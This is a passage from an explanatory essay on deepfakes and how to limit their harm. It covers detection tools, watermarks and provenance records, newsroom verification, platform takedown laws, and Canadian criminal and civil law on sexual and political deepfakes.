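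This is a good argument against crediting AI with a special power to persuade, but it leaves out cost. Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen said in remarks quoted by Xinhua that operators can now produce propaganda very cheaply at a quality that was impossible in 2016, and keep altering a post until a version gets past the moderators. The argument is also a weaker answer to the worry about trust. A politician caught on an unedited tape could always complain about missing context, but before voice clones it was much harder to claim that someone had faked the whole recording, including the voice.

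## Can detection, platform duties and law limit the harm?

If a politician can dismiss any tape as a fake, someone has to be able to show which tapes are genuine. Software and careful journalism can help with that, but they do little for a woman depicted in a sexual deepfake that everyone knows is fake. She needs somebody to take it down, and perhaps a court to punish whoever spread it.

### Detectors, watermarks and provenance records

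Developers train a detector on real and fake examples until it can recognize the traces that generators tend to leave, such as odd patterns in the pixels or lips that don't quite match the speech. A detector works without the forger's cooperation, but a new generator may leave traces that weren't in its training examples. Social media platforms also compress uploads, which removes fine detail. A detector that does well on clean laboratory files can therefore do much worse on a clip that people have reposted several times.

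Livernoche and colleagues tested a detector outside the laboratory, on posts from the 2025 Canadian election. It rarely flagged a real image but missed more than one fake in five. The test covered only still images, so it doesn't show how well a detector would work on video or a cloned voice.

A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI generator puts in its output so that software can recognise it later. In a picture, the generator might shift many pixel values in a secret pattern, by amounts too small to see. Finding the pattern is good evidence that AI made the picture, but failing to find it is very weak evidence that the picture is real. The forger may have used a generator that adds no watermark or switched the feature off in a downloaded model, or heavy editing may have destroyed the signal.

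A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that states where it came from and how it was edited. When someone takes a photograph, the camera computes a hash, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a public key and compute the hash again. If the picture has changed since it was signed, the new hash won't match the signed one.

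Provenance records are the most useful of these tools for someone trying to prove that a recording is genuine, but they are easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't copy the record, and some platforms strip it on upload. Most genuine footage never had a record, so a missing one isn't a sign of forgery. Even a valid record doesn't prove that the scene was real, because someone could point a camera that signs its recordings at a screen playing a deepfake.

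### Why most alarms can be false

When fakes are rare, most of a detector's alarms can also be false. In an invented example, a platform checks 10,000 videos, of which 100 are fake, with a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time on both fake and genuine videos. The detector flags 95 fakes (0.95 × 100) and 495 genuine videos (0.05 × 9,900), so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16 per cent, are correct.

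If half of the videos were fake, the same detector would flag 4,750 fakes and 250 genuine videos, so 95 per cent of its alarms would be correct. A journalist testing one clip that already looks suspicious can therefore trust an alarm more than a platform scanning every upload can.

When fakes are rare, the most important figure is how often the detector wrongly flags genuine files. At the rates Livernoche and colleagues measured, a batch of 10,000 images with 100 fakes would produce about 78 correct alarms and 79 false ones. About half the alarms would be correct, compared with 16 per cent for the invented detector, even though this one misses more fakes. That is still too many false alarms for a platform to label or delete everything the software flags. Wrongly labelling genuine videos as "AI" would also add to the liar's dividend by helping people dismiss real footage as fake. Platforms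 would do better to use the alarms to decide which files a person should look at first.

### What CBC's verification team does

A CBC team of six to eight people checks pictures and video from breaking news and trains colleagues to do the same. One member, David Michael Lamb, said in Review of Journalism's *Newsroom Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* that the team can no longer rely on some signs of fakery that worked a year earlier. Errors in human anatomy were once a clear giveaway, but generators now reproduce anatomy accurately. They can also make realistic sound and show one invented scene from several angles, so footage from a second angle is weaker confirmation than it used to be. Lamb said people get frustrated when they learn a skill and hear a few months later that it is no longer useful.

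CBC has been caught out itself. It had to issue corrections after broadcasting AI-generated aerial "footage" of Hurricane Melissa in October 2025.

Lamb's team now relies more on finding out who shot a video, who posted it and whether that person can be reached. Visual flaws such as an extra finger can expose a fake in seconds, but a clip without them may still be fake. A witness who can describe the scene and supply the original file gives a journalist a reason to believe the clip, and that reason still holds as generators improve.

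Source checking is slow, though, and sometimes inconclusive. Lamb described a video that supposedly showed North Korean soldiers in Russian uniforms preparing to fight in Ukraine. The picture was poor, and the clip showed only the inside of a nondescript building, with no landmarks to check. The team thought it was probably true but didn't have enough evidence to publish it. That caution keeps fakes off the news but also excludes some genuine footage, and a handful of journalists can't check everything on TikTok this way.

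### What can a law make platforms do?

A law can require platforms to screen advertisements, label synthetic media, remove certain material after a complaint, and report publicly on how they handle it. Which of these duties is useful depends on the harm.

Screening is the best fit for scams. The fake Carney investment advertisements ran for only a few hours each, so a complaint-based process would often finish too late. A platform could instead check who the advertiser is and where the link leads before it accepts payment. Scammers can respond with stolen identities or a few harmless advertisements, but each obstacle raises their costs. In September 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, was considering whether to update its impersonation rule to address advertising practices that may help such scams.

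Labels are a weaker protection. The fake Carney car ban carried TikTok's AI label, but some commenters still took it seriously. Andrea Slane, a legal studies professor at Ontario Tech University, told Capital Current, a news site at Carleton University in Ottawa, that sexual deepfakes damage a person's dignity and autonomy even when they are marked as fictional.

In CP24's *Man accused of sharing fake nude image of wife* (2025), the law professor Emily Laidlaw said a regulator can be more useful to many victims than a prosecution because "they just want it quickly taken down."

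### The Take It Down Act

The United States has the clearest removal duty. The Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, requires platforms to let people report intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes. Platforms must then remove the images and any copies within 48 hours, according to FTC advice in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). The Act also makes it a crime to publish such images.

The removal duty took effect in May 2026, and that month the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how to complain about a platform that misses the deadline. The law's record so far is mostly warnings and advice, since it isn't clear how often platforms meet the deadline.

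The deadline would have done little to help Taylor Swift, because the most visible post of deepfakes of her was gone in under a day, well inside the limit. A private person has more to gain, because a platform might otherwise ignore her report for weeks. But she still has to know the images exist before she can report them, and removing them from one site doesn't affect copies on another.

Canada is considering a 24-hour limit in Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The bill would also require platforms to provide tools for flagging content and submit safety plans for the public to read, as the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* explains. Platforms that broke the rules could face penalties of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*.

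The bill was still in committee on 5 December 2026, with amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Much of the argument there has been about other parts of the bill, especially its ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, supports the bill's legal duty for platforms to act responsibly. But in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to the cabinet or to a regulator that doesn't exist yet. One of them is which platforms the law will cover, so nobody can say yet whether it would reach the small sites that specialise in sexual deepfakes.

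### Does fast removal take down lawful speech?

Platforms risk a fine for leaving an unlawful image up too long but usually risk only annoying a user if they delete a lawful one, so their safest policy is to remove whatever anyone reports. MediaPolicy.ca describes this worry as "censorship-by-proxy" in its account of the bill's hate speech provisions, and the incentive is the same for intimate images. A false report could lead a platform to remove a news photograph, a piece of satire or an adult performer's own work. Moderators can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented, and a short deadline gives them little time to find out.

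The usual reply is that intimate images are a much narrower category than hate speech. It is easier to judge whether a picture shows a recognisable person naked than whether a post promotes hatred. Removing a lawful picture is also a less serious mistake than leaving an intimate one up, because a platform can restore a picture it removed but can't recall copies that strangers have saved.

This reply is convincing for sexual deepfakes as long as people can appeal, and Bill C-34 would give users a limited way to dispute removals. It is much less convincing for political deepfakes, because moderators would have to decide what was true or what was a joke. If they wrongly removed a video two days before an election, restoring it after the vote would not undo the harm.

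In June 2026, Canada used election law to ban "sophisticated deepfakes" of political figures, exempting parody and satire (Nichols, 2026, *Canada bans “sophisticated deepfakes” of political figures*).

### The gap in Canada's criminal law

Sharing someone's intimate images without consent has been a crime in Canada since 2015. Parliament wrote the original definition with leaked photographs in mind, and it covered "a visual recording of a person" in which "the person is nude", exposing certain parts of the body or engaged in sexual activity.

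In October 2025, Ontario judge Brian Puddington considered the case of a man accused of sending pictures of his wife to a stranger on Snapchat. One showed her head on another woman's naked body. Puddington called such conduct "morally reprehensible and, frankly, obscene" but ruled that it wasn't the crime the man was accused of, because the naked body was not his wife's.

A Halifax case raised the same problem with newer software. A man who knew of five women from high school took pictures of them from their social media accounts, ran the pictures through "undressing" programs and sent the results to some of the women and to other people. In *R v MSK* (2026), Judge Bronwyn Duffy of the Provincial Court of Nova Scotia accepted that the pictures looked real and that the women had a reasonable expectation of privacy. But she acquitted him of sharing intimate images because an AI-generated body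 was not a "visual recording" of anyone.

The prosecution had a serious argument. An Ontario appeal court had already read "visual recording" broadly, holding that a FaceTime call counts as one. In 2013, before the offence existed, government advisers had warned that altered images could give accused people an easy defence if the definition was too narrow. Robert Diab, a law professor whose work Duffy discussed, asked why sharing a grainy real photograph should be a crime when sharing a convincing doctored one was not.

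Duffy replied that people are entitled to know in advance what the law forbids. Parliament was already debating an amendment to cover deepfakes, which suggested that it thought the existing offence didn't. She also pointed out that the Criminal Code's definition of child pornography does cover deepfakes, because it uses the word "representation" instead of "recording".

The Halifax man still faced some punishment because he had pleaded guilty to criminal harassment and sending an obscene picture. Prosecutors could therefore charge some people who spread sexual deepfakes of adults, but only when their conduct fit another offence.

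### What Bill C-16 changed

Bill C-16, the Protecting Victims Act, closed that gap. It became law on 18 June 2026, and the deepfake provision came into force on 18 July. Department of Justice Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) now covers a "visual representation" made by any electronic or mechanical means, "including by means of artificial intelligence software". It must show an identifiable person as nude, nearly nude, exposing their sexual organs or engaged in explicit sexual activity, and viewers must be likely to mistake it for a real recording of that person.

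The law also makes it a crime to threaten to share such an image, even without demanding anything in return. It raises the maximum sentence from five years to ten, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Protecting Victims Act*.

A court can't convict someone under a definition that didn't exist when he acted. The new wording therefore can't apply to anything the Nova Scotia man in the Ottawa investigation allegedly did before his arrest in February 2026. That may be why most of his charges are for harassment, threats and obscenity.

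Critics disagree about whether the definition is too narrow or too broad. According to Marck's *Intimate Image Abuse in the Age of Deepfakes*, the National Association of Women and the Law objects to requiring that viewers be likely to mistake the image for a real one. A realistic sexual picture of a real woman in outer space would fool nobody but could still humiliate her. The association would require only that her body look reasonably convincing. Someone who adds a large "AI-generated" label to a picture might also escape the offence, though no court appears to have decided that yet.

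*Canada's new proposed law to outlaw explicit deepfakes* (2026), a Canadian privacy lawyer's analysis of the bill as first introduced, raised the opposite concern, that the bill's defence for images that serve the public good might not protect crude political commentary such as satire. A court could then strike the provision down as an unjustified limit on free expression. Narcity's *MPs amend bill to include 'nearly nude' deepfakes* reported that MPs later widened the definition by adding "nearly nude", although Bloc Québécois MP Rhéal Fortin objected that the phrase was too vague.

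### Suing under provincial law

A criminal case needs proof beyond a reasonable doubt and a prosecutor willing to bring it. In several provinces a victim can sue instead, with a lower standard of proof. How well these laws cover deepfakes depends on their wording:

| Province | Does its intimate-image law cover deepfakes? |
|---|---|
| Manitoba | Yes. It has a separate category for fake images, including those made entirely by AI. |
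| British Columbia and Saskatchewan | Yes, if someone altered a real image. Coverage of wholly generated images is less certain. |
| Alberta | No. The government announced plans in March 2026 to add them. |
| Ontario | It appears to have no such law. |

British Columbia's government says its law covers AI-generated images. The privacy lawyer disagrees and gives the Swift pictures as an example of what the law would miss, since they seem to have been new images rather than edited photographs.

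In Ontario, a victim would have to rely on more general claims that judges have developed. One is for publicly placing somebody in a false light, which an Ontario court first recognised in 2019. This claim fits deepfakes better than a claim about leaked secrets, but the victim would have to persuade a court to apply it without a statute written for her situation.

A statute may go unused. Marck found no reported decisions on the right to sue that Alberta created in 2017. A lawsuit costs money and can force a victim to discuss the images in court, and she usually needs to know whom to sue.

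### Should making a sexual deepfake be a crime?

Bill C-16's offence for sexual deepfakes covers only sharing them or threatening to share them, so someone who makes one of an adult and keeps it private does not commit the offence. Some MPs nonetheless described the bill as a ban on creating them.

The case for criminalising the creation of sexual deepfakes is that the maker has already used the woman's likeness sexually without her consent, and that she cannot control what happens to the file. He may share it years later, or someone may steal it. If creation were a crime, police who found hundreds of such pictures of a man's classmates could act before he posted any.

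Lara Karaian, a criminologist at Carleton University, objects to treating everyone who makes these images as a predator. She told Capital Current that early research suggested many makers were hobbyists experimenting for their own pleasure. She said people don't ask permission to fantasise about someone, but technology now leaves a record of the fantasy. She accepts that the people depicted can suffer real distress.

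A creation offence would also be hard to enforce without searching people's devices, and police would seldom have grounds to do that until an image had spread. The offence would be most useful as an extra charge against someone already under investigation, so a law against sharing and threats covers most of the conduct that a victim or the police are likely to discover.

Laws against companies that offer "undressing" software might prevent more harm than prosecuting users one at a time, but they are difficult to write. Minnesota passed a ban, and xAI, which makes Grok, sued to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemned the apps but argued that the ban was so broad that it was clearly unconstitutional. Canadian courts allow reasonable limits on expression, so a narrower ban might survive in Canada even if Minnesota's fails.

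### Anonymous and foreign offenders

These offences don't help much if nobody knows who made the image. "It really could be anybody," Slane told Capital Current. In the Ottawa case, police took months to identify a suspect, even though he was in Canada. The operators of a scam page or a Russian propaganda network may be in a country that won't extradite them, whatever the maximum sentence.

Courts and regulators can reach the companies between the offender and the audience more easily than they can reach the offender. Marck argues that Alberta should let judges order a platform to remove an image, a search engine to stop listing it and an internet company to reveal who posted it. A platform that sells advertising in Canada has a reason to obey. A pornography site abroad may ignore a removal order, but far fewer people will find the image there if the page no longer appears in searches for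 the victim's name.
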